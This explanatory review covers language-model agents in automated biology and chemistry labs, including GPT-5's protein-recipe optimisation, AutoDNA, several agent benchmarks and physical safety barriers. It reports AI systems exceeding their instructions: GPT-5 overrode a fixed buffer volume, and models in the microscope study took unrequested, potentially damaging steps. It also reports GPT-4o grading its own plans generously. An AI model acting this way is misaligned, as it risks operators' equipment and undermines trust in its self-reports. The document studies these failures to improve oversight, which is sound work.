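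The schema was a useful check because it did not depend on GPT-5's reasoning, but it could still miss a bad design. Two of 480 plates had basic flaws that people discovered only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more ingredients, so the wells held more than 20 microlitres. The team added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

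Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were rare, affecting less than 1% of the designs the robots ran. That figure excludes designs the schema rejected and includes only flaws that someone noticed. A plate with no protein is hard to miss, but if GPT-5 had accidentally halved the dose of one ingredient, the result would have looked like an ordinary poor recipe.

The team also prompted a second language model to act as a principal investigator and to critique and score the designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in two rounds when the team didn't use scores. Smith and colleagues could not establish whether the scoring helped, so the study offers little support for using one language model to vet another's experiments.

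### Six rounds in six months

People changed the conditions of the experiment between rounds, as well as passing the results back to GPT-5.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no example recipes or data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | People began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
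| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 had the internet, analysis tools, fuller data and the benchmark paper; people supplied new DNA and better lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The team scored GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric by human experts |

The mixtures in the table add up to 28,008. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in their results, but 36,000 on more than 580 plates in their discussion. OpenAI also used 36,000 in its announcement. Smith and colleagues do not reconcile these counts in the main text. The discrepancy doesn't affect the cost result, but it makes the error rate of two plates in 480 less certain, because another hundred plates may belong in the total.

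In round 0, GPT-5 noted in its notebook entries that repeats of the same mixture varied too much, with standard deviations above 40% of the mean. Staff had to find the cause by testing the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and altered others that were forming solids. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

Performance improved sharply in round 3. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that GPT-5 received its new tools and the benchmark paper at the same time as the laboratory switched to better DNA and lysate. No one can say how much each change contributed, because the team never tested them separately. There is some evidence that GPT-5's own knowledge mattered. Before it had the benchmark paper, it suggested potassium phosphate, ribose and cheaper precursors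 of the building blocks of RNA, all of which were important in Jewett's recipe.

### Where the 40% saving came from

The cheapest mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the benchmark. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than the benchmark, so the mixture itself cost about $1,283 a litre. The saving came partly from a cheaper mixture and partly from a higher yield.

GPT-5 probably wasn't responsible for most of the reduction in cost per litre. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the benchmark's cost. Jewett's recipe uses 30% lysate by volume and 8.7 nanomolar DNA, while Ginkgo's standard protocol used 25% and 5 nanomolar. Smith and colleagues list Ginkgo's amounts as standard for all their reactions unless otherwise noted, and neither lysate nor DNA appears among the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary.

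The published costs allow a rough estimate of how much using less lysate mattered. The cost of everything other than lysate and DNA fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. Subtracting these amounts leaves about $1,530 a litre for lysate and DNA in the benchmark and $1,200 in the new mixture. If Ginkgo had still spent $1,530 a litre on them and got the same yield, a gram of protein would have cost about $530, which is 24% less than the benchmark. GPT-5's choice of ingredients may have helped the reaction do well with less lysate, but people seem to have decided to use less.

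Smith and colleagues also did not test the new mixtures side by side with Jewett's recipe. They took the benchmark's yield from Jewett's publication and used their own lysate and a slightly modified piece of DNA for the new mixtures, so some of the extra yield may come from these materials. Running Jewett's recipe with the same lysate and DNA would have shown how much.

The yield of 3.04 grams per litre came from 2-millilitre tubes, with four repeats. Smith and colleagues report that people ran the tube tests by hand after the robots had screened mixtures in 384-well plates. In the plates, the same mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because the reactions got less oxygen. That was barely above the 0.25 they estimated for the benchmark. Of the six leading mixtures in the paper, the one with the highest yield in the plates came fifth in the tubes, so the robots' screening only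 partly predicted the final test. Plate results for that mixture were also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.58 around a mean of 0.78. All six mixtures still beat the benchmark in tubes, at $422 to $470 a gram, so the finding doesn't depend on a single mixture.

Whether the saving extends to other proteins is less clear. The team tried one of the six mixtures on 12 other proteins and could see six of them on a standard gel, while a second test detected nine. Smith and colleagues did not report what these proteins cost to make or how much the old recipe would have produced, so the 40% figure applies only to the green protein.

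GPT-5's explanations need more testing than its recipes do. In round 5, mixtures containing a compound called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 proposed that such compounds stabilise RNA and help ribosomes work. But GPT-5 also chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and those mixtures may have had other advantages. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they require further experiments.

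"Honestly, it's a pretty big deal," Jewett said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the results measurable but the limitations significant. All the paper's authors were current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the work, and Ginkgo sells the improved mixture. The paper had not been peer reviewed by June, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

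### What "minimal human involvement" left to people

Ginkgo Bioworks announced that the system had worked "with minimal human involvement". This is a fair description of choosing the individual mixtures and moving the plates, but people did a lot of other work. According to the paper's list of contributions, eight people prepared lysate, five mixed stock solutions, eight loaded and unloaded materials, and six monitored the laboratory remotely, with some people doing more than one job. Others made the DNA and purified the protein for calibration.

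People also set the goal. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that the two companies had brainstormed possible problems before choosing this one, and that people had set the experimental guardrails. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the instruments. Smith and colleagues say they kept GPT-5 away from this task so that it would explore the biology rather than debug laboratory code.

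### AutoDNA's agents and instruments

AutoDNA's agents do write that code. The 2025 preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) described the system, and Nature published a later version of the work in November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as to test samples for a particular genetic sequence. A planner agent coordinates the response with help from specialist agents. One searches the literature, another tracks the reagents in stock, and a third suggests reasons for disappointing results.

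When the planner has a procedure, a programming agent turns it into code. An execution agent then schedules the instruments, runs the code and sends the results back to the planner, which decides whether to try again. Robotic arms and pipettes transfer samples between more than 20 instruments, including heaters, a centrifuge, a fluorescence reader and a DNA sequencer.

Instruments from different manufacturers respond to different commands, so AutoDNA represents each one as a few simple operations with written descriptions. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one operation for setting the temperature and another for starting. The programming agent writes these operations using the instruments' technical documents. In a test without the documents, it produced only outline code that no instrument could run.

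Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, says that human experts still have to configure the instruments in many other automated laboratories. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University who was not involved, called AutoDNA remarkable for its autonomy and for how readily it works with different equipment. The news site Freedom Bunker reported both comments.

### Recovering from errors during a run

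Wu and colleagues give examples of AutoDNA correcting its own errors at different stages. In one case, the programming agent was preparing a test for genetic material and left out the step that transfers reagents into the wells, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found the omission by comparing its code with the instrument descriptions, and added the step.

Another problem arose during a run of different experiments requested by three users, when two of the procedures needed the same heater. The execution agent paused the second procedure and reported the conflict. The programming agent rewrote that part of the code to use a thermal cycler, which could hold the samples at the same temperature. The execution agent then continued the run, adding instructions for moving the tubes as it went.

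Software can detect both problems from the code or the schedule. Wu and colleagues do not describe AutoDNA recovering from a physical accident, such as a dropped tube or a pipette that draws up air. They suspect that clumping magnetic beads caused most of the remaining errors in the DNA it made, a problem neither the agents nor the team had solved. The 2026 preprint *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* warns of silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups in agent-run biology.

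### Four demonstrations

The Nature paper reports four applications, which Freedom Bunker summarises. The preprint describes earlier versions of the first three in more detail.

| Task | Reported result | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Making DNA with an enzyme | Yield matched procedures that experts had optimised | Published results |
| Running several protocols at once | 3.2 times faster | In the preprint, running them one after another |
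| Storing text in DNA | Exact recovery | The original text |
| Finding a cancer mutation | KRAS G13D identified | An earlier clinical test |

**DNA synthesis.** An enzyme adds one letter of DNA at a time. Each new letter carries a chemical block that prevents further growth until another reaction removes it. If a fraction p of the strands gains the right letter at each step, only pⁿ are correct after n letters, so a small increase in p can greatly increase the share of long strands that are correct. In the preprint, AutoDNA's agents tried six versions of the procedure, changing the washing solution, adding a detergent and raising several concentrations. The yield per letter rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. After they shortened the reaction, the yield fell to 97.8% and they stopped.

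Wu and colleagues checked the optimised procedure by making a DNA strand of eight letters. Using a gel, which separates DNA by length, they measured an average yield of 97.7% per letter, or about 83% for the whole strand. Sequencing, an independent measurement, agreed well, with errors at 2.7% of positions. But the proportion of correct letters varied from 94.3% to 98.9% along the strand, so the 0.2-percentage-point drop that ended the search may have been noise. The preprint reports only one such search and compares the yield with a published figure, not with what an expert could achieve on the same machines.

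**Concurrent protocols.** In the preprint, running related synthesis procedures together took 399 minutes instead of 1,435 in sequence, a 3.6-fold speed-up, partly because a pipette could fill several tubes in one movement. The gain was smaller for the three users with different requests, whose experiments took 304 minutes instead of 473. Running everything in sequence is an easy baseline to beat, because a technician would normally start another job while the first one was incubating.

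The agents encoded a 46-byte quotation, "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change", in 78 DNA strands of eight letters each. Four letters gave the strand's position, three carried data and one was for error correction. AutoDNA made the strands, stored them, sequenced them and recovered the sentence. The preprint reports that this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, and that people only replenished the reagents. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) gives a figure of 11,382 operations for the Nature version.

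With that many operations, a run would almost never succeed if each operation had a one in 1,000 chance of failing and any failure ruined the run. At one in 10,000, about a third of runs would succeed. The equipment must therefore be very reliable, or the process must tolerate some failures. One successful cycle doesn't show how often later cycles would succeed, and Wu and colleagues do not say how many attempts they made.

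AutoDNA found the cancer mutation KRAS G13D in a DNA sample. KRAS is a gene involved in cell growth, and G13D is a change to one amino acid in the protein it codes for. Clinical tests had already detected the mutation, according to Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*, so the developers could compare AutoDNA's result with an outside one. But a test on a single positive sample can't measure how often the system gives false alarms. That would also require testing samples known to lack the mutation.

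A small test in the preprint is better in this respect. AutoDNA and people working by hand tested the same eight samples for a genetic sequence and agreed on all of them: five positive and three negative. The user had set the fluorescence level that counted as positive. Eight samples are enough to show that the procedure works but too few to measure an error rate.

People still restock AutoDNA and maintain its instruments. 中村 adds that the demonstrations show that the system can run particular experiments on equipment people have prepared, not that it could take on any kind of research.

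### Known answers and open questions

Anyone can check the result of the text-storage task by comparing the stored sentence with the one read back from the DNA, without judging whether a benchmark was fair or an interpretation reasonable. A faulty process is extremely unlikely to produce the right sentence by luck, because 46 bytes can represent 2³⁶⁸ different messages. The comparison also tests every stage of the experiment, since a serious enough failure in making, storing or reading the DNA would garble the sentence.

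Even so, exact recovery shows only that the errors were few enough to correct. Each strand exists in many copies, and comparing them can correct errors in individual copies. The sentence could be recovered exactly even if about one copy in six was defective, as the preprint's yield would suggest. Someone who saw only the final text would not know that the beads had clumped.

The choice of sentence also slightly weakens the test. It is a popular quotation, often misattributed to Stephen Hawking, and the planner agent handled both the encoding and the decoding, so a language model could conceivably complete a damaged version from memory. A string of random characters would have removed this doubt. The developers have released their code, sequencing data and agent outputs, so outsiders can repeat the decoding with conventional software, which could not fill in missing text from memory.

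No one knows the lowest possible cost of making the protein, so the team had to measure GPT-5's success at Ginkgo against an earlier recipe, and the size of the improvement depends on what else changed. Verifying an explanation, such as the one about spermidine, is harder still because someone has to think of the alternatives and design experiments to rule them out. The A-Lab's critics found that its software had not done this when it identified apparently new compounds.

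Laboratories can include samples with known answers in open-ended experiments. Every Ginkgo plate had three wells of purified protein at each of 15 known concentrations, which would help to reveal false values from the fluorescence reader. These wells would not reveal that part of a cost saving came from using less lysate. AutoDNA's operators could similarly mix samples of known mutation status into routine tests without telling the agents which they were. This would give a running estimate of the error rate, which a single demonstration can't provide.

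### Controls on what an agent can make

A laboratory that takes typed requests also needs limits on what it will produce. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* describes how the features that make automated biology convenient create security risks. Computer control exposes a laboratory to cyberattack, and remote operation gives access to people who are off site. Linked instruments may complete a process, such as synthesising a pathogen, that no single instrument could. These risks exist whether a person or an AI system designs the experiment, and the people and organisations running the laboratory remain accountable for its safety.

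At Ginkgo, GPT-5 had little opportunity to make anything dangerous. People supplied the DNA, so GPT-5 could change how efficiently the reaction made protein but not which protein it made. It could suggest new ingredients but not buy them. Staff obtained some, but left out most of the enzymes it suggested because they could not find a commercial supplier. The rules that Smith and colleagues describe cover stock, volumes and plate layout, not whether a product is hazardous, so a version that let GPT-5 write the DNA sequence would need an additional check.

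AutoDNA already makes DNA to order. Its reagent agent rules out procedures that need materials the laboratory doesn't have, but Wu and colleagues describe no screening of the requested sequences or the people requesting them. They hope to offer such laboratories as a service to non-experts. Many commercial DNA suppliers compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms before filling them, and a laboratory that synthesises its own DNA bypasses that check unless it screens sequences itself.

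The eight-letter strands in the storage demonstration were harmless because they could code for only two amino acids. But Wu and colleagues cite the ability to make longer strands as an advantage of enzymatic synthesis, and screening sequences will matter more as strands get longer. The safest place for screening would be between the agents and the synthesiser, in software that the agents cannot rewrite, where it would act as an interlock against prohibited sequences.

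## What language-model agents get wrong at laboratory instruments

The Ginkgo and AutoDNA teams showed that language-model agents can get useful results in a laboratory, but published little about how often the agents fail. Other researchers have measured this by giving agents a fixed set of tasks and counting mistakes, though few of these tests use real equipment. According to *ChemWorld* (2026), a paper on simulated chemistry experiments for agents, sample supply, instrument access and slow turnaround limit how often researchers can repeat a test on real materials under closely matched conditions.

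### Operating an atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a sharp tip across it. The tip sits at the end of a flexible strip called a cantilever, which bends as the surface rises and falls. A control loop raises or lowers the tip to keep the contact steady. A careless movement can break the tip or scratch the sample.

In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected language models to an atomic force microscope through a system called AILA. A planner reads the user's request and passes it to one of two agents. The first operates the microscope by searching its documentation, then writing and running a Python script that moves the tip or starts a scan. The second analyses the images. If either agent can't finish a task, it outputs "NEED HELP" and the software passes the task on.

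Mandal and colleagues wrote 100 tasks, 56 basic and 44 advanced, and ran all of them on the physical microscope. A typical multi-step task was to take an image of graphite and calculate the friction and roughness of its surface. They tested four models from 2024. The models' error rates are consistent with three attempts at each task, or 300 per model.

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common errors |
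|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | Faulty code |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | Giving the task to the wrong agent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | Faulty code |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.7% | Faulty code, giving the task to the wrong agent |

GPT-4o succeeded in 88.3% of attempts at tasks that needed only the documentation, 33.3% at tasks that needed only image analysis, and 23.3% at tasks that combined the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did surprisingly poorly, given that it had outperformed other models in earlier tests of materials science knowledge. A rerun with different connecting software gave similar results, which suggests that the problem was in the model.

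In some failures, the model did the task but also took steps that nobody had requested. In one test, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever but also moved the tip, which could have damaged it. In another, it took an image and calculated friction as asked, then kept going with further steps. Other models did similar things. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models were acting from memory instead of following the instructions, but they did not test that explanation.

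When a script crashes, AILA returns the error message to the model and lets it try again, up to 20 times. This can't catch a script that does more than the user asked, because such a script runs without crashing.

It is unclear how often GPT-4o failed to follow instructions. Mandal and colleagues say it did so in 15% of attempts, but their error categories then add up to 38.3%, not the reported total of 29%. A rate of 5.7% would make the total correct.

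In response, the team hid the documentation for the most sensitive operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and added rules to the prompt. AILA then declined to install outside software when asked, as intended. Hiding documentation makes the model less likely to write a dangerous command, but only an enforced operating limit would block one it wrote anyway.

In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Pro, controlled a robot arm that poured liquids and used a balance and a pH meter. In one task the model had to bring a solution to a pH of about 5, choosing each step from 11 types of action. Before each action, software checked that the command was well formed, fitted the stage of the experiment and was physically possible. For example, it would block the arm from picking up the pH meter while still holding a test tube.

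Wang and colleagues then let the model consult notes the system had made after earlier runs. The software blocked 60% fewer of the model's proposed actions, and the pH task took 48% less time. The drop in blocked actions is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of mistake the software checks for. The two studies' figures cannot be compared directly because their instruments, tasks and scoring differ.

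### Writing protocols for a liquid-handling robot

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington state, built AutoLabs to plan experiments for a commercial robot called Big Kahuna. The robot can mix, heat, stir and filter samples, and PNNL (2026) estimates that it allows five to ten times as many experiments as is practical by hand. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) described the system in a preprint, *AutoLabs*, and Scientific Reports published the study in June 2026.

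A user describes an experiment in ordinary language. A supervisor agent divides the work among other agents, which clarify the request, calculate quantities, assign chemicals to vials, add steps such as heating, and write out the procedure. Python functions do much of the chemical arithmetic. A program made mostly of fixed rules converts the procedure into a file for the robot. The team found that the rules could produce these files without errors, while language models sometimes could not.

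The easiest of the five test experiments called for eight solutions of naphthalene in methanol. The hardest involved reacting acetic acid with four alcohols for six different lengths of time and moving vials between two plates. Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations, which differed in the model, the number of agents, the tools and the type of self-check. They ran each configuration ten times, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *Inside AutoLabs*. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025 that reasons step by step before answering.

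The team wrote a correct procedure for each experiment and scored the agents against it in two ways. One score measured errors in the final contents of the vials. The other, called F1, compared the steps:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the agent's steps that match the correct procedure, and R is the share of the correct steps that the agent included. Leaving out steps lowers R, and adding unnecessary steps lowers P.

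The choice of model mattered most. The reasoning model reduced errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. With several agents and repeated self-checks, AutoLabs scored above 0.89 for its steps on difficult syntheses. That is a good score for a draft, but if precision and recall are both 0.89, about one in nine of the steps it writes is wrong and about one in nine required steps is missing.

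Most of this evidence concerns written plans, and Rock-Torcivia reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments. The final version of AutoLabs always produced files that the robot's software could load for the first four experiments, but occasionally had problems with the fifth. Files that load can still contain errors, such as specifying the wrong amount of acid.

Working with an expert systems engineer improved AutoLabs's results considerably, but the expert overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands and a stray delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the protocols were less accurate than those AutoLabs produced alone. A user's wrong answer can replace a reasonable guess by the model.

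### Why self-checks fix some errors and add others

AutoLabs checks its protocols in two ways. In a guided check, the model answers separate questions about common mistakes, such as whether it has chosen the right set of vials. In an unguided check, it rereads the whole conversation and procedure and rewrites anything that looks wrong. It repeats this until it finds no more errors, up to five times.

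Rock-Torcivia reports that guided checks improved the steps more, while unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts. But unguided checks also introduced inefficiencies, such as adding water redundantly.

Rechecking a protocol can help because writing one means keeping track of many requirements at once. Panapitiya and colleagues saw models forget their original instructions during long conversations. Asking about one requirement directs the model's attention back to it, and recalculating a quantity can reveal an arithmetic error.

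The check is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. In the hardest experiment, the acid and alcohol should have a combined concentration of 4 moles per litre. If the model misreads this as 4 moles per litre of each, it can recalculate every amount, get the same wrong answers and approve the protocol.

A review can also damage a correct protocol. One vial in that experiment needs about 0.23 millilitres of acetic acid, 0.16 of methanol, 0.10 of catalyst solution and 1.51 of water, for a total of 2 millilitres. If the reviewing model missed the existing water step and added another 1.51 millilitres to follow the instruction to make up the remaining volume with water, the concentrations would fall by 43%. If it only split the water into two additions, the procedure would just take longer.

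Whether a review helps overall depends on how good the protocol was to begin with. Suppose a protocol has 50 steps, and each review corrects half of the wrong steps but spoils 1% of the right ones. If w steps are wrong beforehand, the expected number afterwards is

0.5w + 0.01(50 − w) = 0.49w + 0.5

One review reduces the number of wrong steps in a protocol from four to about 2.5 on average, but introduces an average of 0.5 wrong steps into a protocol that had none. The break-even point is about one wrong step. Further reviews move the average towards that number from either side, so under these assumptions they never bring it down to zero.

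*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites evidence that language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It also notes that the developers of ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

An AutoLabs self-check is therefore useful for editing a procedure, but it does not verify it. The system's Python calculators, its tests against the robot's physical limits and the human review before a run are more independent checks. A simple program could also add up the volumes in each vial and reject any total other than 2 millilitres, which would catch the extra water every time, even if the self-check missed it.

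### Recognising hazards in camera images

A robot that moves around a laboratory also has to notice hazards that its instructions don't mention. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this from images. They recorded scenes at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, then built 164 tasks around those scenes. Depending on the danger, the right response was to go ahead, check something first, stop and alert a person, or refuse.

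The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a separate open-ended test, they had to name the hazards, explain the risks and write a safe plan. Sun and colleagues averaged ten measures from this test into a safety score out of 100. They also counted how often each model underestimated the danger in the more serious cases.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Serious risks underestimated |
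|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human annotators | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 32B, a model for robots | 74.1% | 36.6 | 50.0% |

Multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to performance on the other tests. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score of these models, yet it underestimated nearly half of the serious risks. A model can learn what to look for from the listed answers, but a robot in a laboratory has to notice an open bottle without a prompt.

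The safety score counts false alarms as well as missed hazards. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors the experts had marked, but only 42% of the factors it named were on the experts' list. Missing a hazard is usually worse than naming one that isn't there, although people may start to ignore a robot that raises too many alarms.

The models had particular trouble with transparent glassware. Maps of their attention showed that it was concentrated on opaque, high-contrast objects, with little on clear containers. Sharper images helped, and close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful than distant views for judging fine detail. Better cameras might therefore fix some of these errors without changing the model.

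GPT-4o graded parts of the test, including its own answers. It gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100 for being workable and safe, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. The human annotators' plans scored 88.4, and 85.4% of them matched. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, so the match rate may understate the quality of GPT-4o's plans. But the gap between its score and its match rate is large enough that Sun and colleagues warn against relying on the model's grades alone.

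No robot carried out any of the plans. The results show whether models released up to late 2025 could recognise a danger in a picture, which is necessary for safe behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

### Choosing the next step after an action

A robot's plan can become wrong as soon as something unexpected happens. If it tries to put a weight on a balance and misses, it should base its next step on the balance's reading, not on the weight it meant to add. *Labference* (2026) describes a test of this ability in a simulated laboratory.

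In the version tested so far, a sample of unknown mass is already on the balance, and weights of 10, 20, 50 and 100 grams lie on the table. The robot has to reach a target mass by adding exactly one weight. If the balance reads 130 grams and the target is 180, the robot should add the 50-gram weight. The test scores the choice of weight separately from the completed transfer.

Two of the systems, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The test's developers trained each on 180 demonstrations. In the third system, a GPT model controlled the arm using camera images and data on the robot's position.

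| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The first two systems did no better than chance, since picking one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time. They could often move a weight competently, but their training doesn't seem to have taught them how to choose one. In one trial the balance read 170 grams and the target was 180, but π0.5 carefully added the 100-gram weight. The developers also noticed these systems picking the same weight repeatedly when the task required different ones.

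The GPT-driven system, by contrast, always chose correctly, but it failed twice when weights slipped or fell after a poor grip. It also needed about 30 minutes of computing per trial for some 50 seconds of movement. The simulator paused while the model was working, but a real chemical reaction would not.

These figures are preliminary. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the GPT trials used different conditions from the others. The developers also designed a centrifuge task, in which the second tube must go opposite wherever the first one landed, but have published results only for the easier form of the weighing task.

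### How far test scores predict behaviour at a bench

Models that did well on an easier test often did poorly on a harder one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on materials science questions but struggled to operate the microscope, and the GPT-driven robot chose the right weight but sometimes dropped it. Low scores on the easier tests are therefore more informative than high ones. A model that fails to detect a glass beaker in a clear photograph will probably also miss it at a bench, but detecting it in the photograph doesn't show that the model can avoid knocking it over.

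Mandal and colleagues found that the phrasing of a request could also determine whether GPT-4o completed all of a task or only part of it, and that detailed prompts worked better. A success rate measured with one set of prompts may not hold for users who phrase their requests differently.

The age of the models especially limits the microscope and AutoLabs results. Newer models would probably make fewer coding mistakes, so the 2024 error rates are a poor estimate of what a laboratory would see today. The kinds of error are more useful than the rates for deciding what a laboratory should test for.

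Tests of this size also can't establish the reliability that long unattended runs need. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n, so after 100 such trials the rate could still be as high as about 3%. A dependable 100-step run requires each step to fail at most once in 2,000 attempts, and showing that would take about 6,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Mandal and colleagues made about 300 attempts per model, and GPT-4o failed 87 of its attempts.

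A laboratory deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised would learn more from repeated trials on its own instrument, with the model version and prompts it plans to use. Those trials would still cover only tasks whose correct outcome someone already knows.

### Real results with untested explanations

A laboratory assay shows whether a result occurred, but Ding and colleagues point out that it doesn't test the agent's explanation of why. They warn that readers may trust the explanation because the measurement reported with it is sound.

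Suppose an agent is looking for ways to make an enzyme work faster. It adds sodium citrate, and the reaction rate doubles in all ten repeats. The agent explains that traces of copper were blocking the enzyme and that citrate binds copper. This is chemically reasonable, but sodium citrate is slightly alkaline, and adding it also raised the pH from 6.5 to 7.2. The enzyme may work faster at the higher pH.

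Repeating the experiment won't show which explanation is right, because both predict that the rate will double every time. The agent needs to vary the citrate and the pH separately.

| Mixture | Rate if copper is the cause | Rate if pH is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| pH 6.5, no citrate | 1 | 1 |
| pH 6.5, with citrate | 2 | 1 |
| pH 7.2, no citrate | 1 | 2 |
| pH 7.2, with citrate | 2 | 2 |

The original experiment compared only the first and last mixtures, for which the two explanations predict the same results. Testing the middle two mixtures can distinguish between the explanations.

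If citrate doubles the rate at a constant pH of 6.5, pH is not the cause, but citrate might be stabilising the enzyme in some way that doesn't involve copper. The most direct test is to remove the copper from all the ingredients, confirm its removal with a separate measurement, and then compare the rates with and without citrate at pH 6.5. If the agent's copper explanation is right, the enzyme should already work at the faster rate without citrate, and adding citrate should make no further difference. If citrate still doubles the rate, the copper explanation is wrong.

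A robot could run all of these mixtures on a corner of one plate. But an agent whose only goal is a faster reaction has little reason to run them, because it already has a recipe that works. People can change that by making the explanation part of the task and requiring the agent to state beforehand what result would count against that explanation. Ding and colleagues describe a system called Popper that takes this approach. It tests hypotheses by trying to falsify them and limits how often it accepts a false one.

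Such checks are still rare. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, most of them working on computational problems, and rated nine as running a closed loop. Only one, a materials-research system from 2020 called CAMEO, had an external check on its results inside the loop, and it did not use a language model.

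## Physical hazards and safety barriers in self-driving laboratories

Most of the agents' mistakes described so far wasted time or materials. In a chemistry laboratory, a wrong command can also break an instrument or start a fire, and at night there may be nobody there to switch off a heater.

### What can go wrong in an empty laboratory

The most serious chemical hazard is a runaway reaction. Many reactions give off heat, and a hotter mixture reacts faster and so releases heat faster. Cooling also increases as the vessel warms, but more slowly. Above some temperature, cooling can't keep up, and the mixture may boil over or burst the vessel within minutes.

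Other accidents can happen even when the chemistry is simple. Household bleach mixed with acid releases chlorine, a poisonous gas, so a robot that takes a bottle from the wrong slot can produce it even while making every programmed movement correctly. A leaking tube can let solvent vapour reach a hotplate. A dropped vial leaves glass and liquid where the robot will set down the next one. Robot arms can hit instruments, each other or a person who has come in to fix something.

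Few such accidents are on public record. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a small one from the Hein Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A powder-weighing device there has a glass door that opens on command, and the door has broken more than once because a programmer left out the command to open it.

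*Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which proposes safety barriers, lists overheated reactions, robot collisions, mixed-up materials and lapses in biological containment among the incidents at self-driving laboratories. It gives no dates, places or references for them. A better-documented robot accident happened in 2021 at a warehouse of the online grocer Ocado in south London. Three robots collided and started a fire that about 100 firefighters tackled, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database.

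This short list doesn't show that self-driving laboratories are safe, because nobody can calculate an accident rate without a count of unattended hours or a duty to report near-misses. Zhang and colleagues suggest an international reporting system like the one in aviation. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safeguards become essential as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry.

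### Rules that cover several machines at once

Most equipment has some built-in limits. A hotplate may have a fixed maximum temperature, and an arm's software may reject coordinates that would drive it into the floor. These limits cover one device at a time, so the arm may still hit another arm.

The RABIT software intercepts each command in an experiment's script and checks it against rules for the whole workbench. For example, an arm may enter a device only if the device's door is open, and the door may close only if no arm is inside. RABIT tracks which doors are open, what each arm is holding and which containers are full. After each command, it reads the state of the devices and compares it with what the command should have produced. If a command breaks a rule or the states differ, RABIT halts the experiment and alerts the user.

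Wattoo and colleagues tested RABIT with cheap robot arms and cardboard copies of the instruments. It detected every violation they staged to trigger its rules. They then asked a collaborator to put mistakes into the scripts, as an inexperienced programmer might. RABIT detected all the mistakes involving doors but missed a collision between two arms. The arms came from different manufacturers and used separate coordinate systems, and converting between them left an average error of 3 centimetres. The team solved this by letting only one arm move at a time, or by confining each arm to its own side of an imaginary wall.

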